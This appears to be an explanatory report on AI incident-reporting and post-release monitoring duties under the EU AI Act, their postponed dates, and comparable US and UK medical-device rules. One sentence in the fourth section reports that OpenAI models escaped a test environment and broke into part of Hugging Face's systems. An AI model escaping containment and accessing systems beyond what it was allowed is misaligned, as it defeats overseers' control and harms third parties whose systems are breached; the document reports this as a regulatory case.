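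The EU's AI Act sets two main duties to monitor *high-risk* AI systems after release. These are mostly systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, or safety components of regulated products. Ordinary chatbots and companion apps usually fall outside the category.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organisations using the system or from other sources. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death.

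In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The dates are now:

| | Date |
|---|---|
| General start of the AI Act, including Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Guidance and a template for monitoring plans due | 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
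| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duties in Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little effect until December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed until then. The European Union's *Entry into Force and Application*, the amended article on dates, does not list the chapter containing the two duties among those postponed. Even after December 2027, a system already on the market is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

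Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI informed the office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Mengesha and colleagues add that no EU body has to combine the reports or publish them. They describe the comparable laws in California and, from 2027, New York as even narrower, because they cover only a few developers and mainly catastrophic harms.

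American medical-device rules give manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor devices throughout their lifetime and to report most serious incidents within 15 days.

All these reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If a harmed user leaves and never contacts the company, it has nothing to report and no deadline starts. Article 72 requires more initiative from providers, but it refers to the lifetime of the system rather than what happens to each user, and it doesn't require providers to look for people who stopped using the system. The template due in 2027 could include a question about how many people a provider has lost contact with, though the article doesn't require this.

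Medical-device law comes closest to requiring companies to follow up with former users. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices after release, and the study plan must explain, where applicable, how the manufacturer will follow patients. The FDA can also make such a study a condition of approval. Under British rules, manufacturers are expected to follow patients clinically after a device is released or justify not doing so. A well-designed study of this kind would keep following people who had stopped using the device. But these rules apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover someone who uses a general chatbot as a therapist and then quits. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder.
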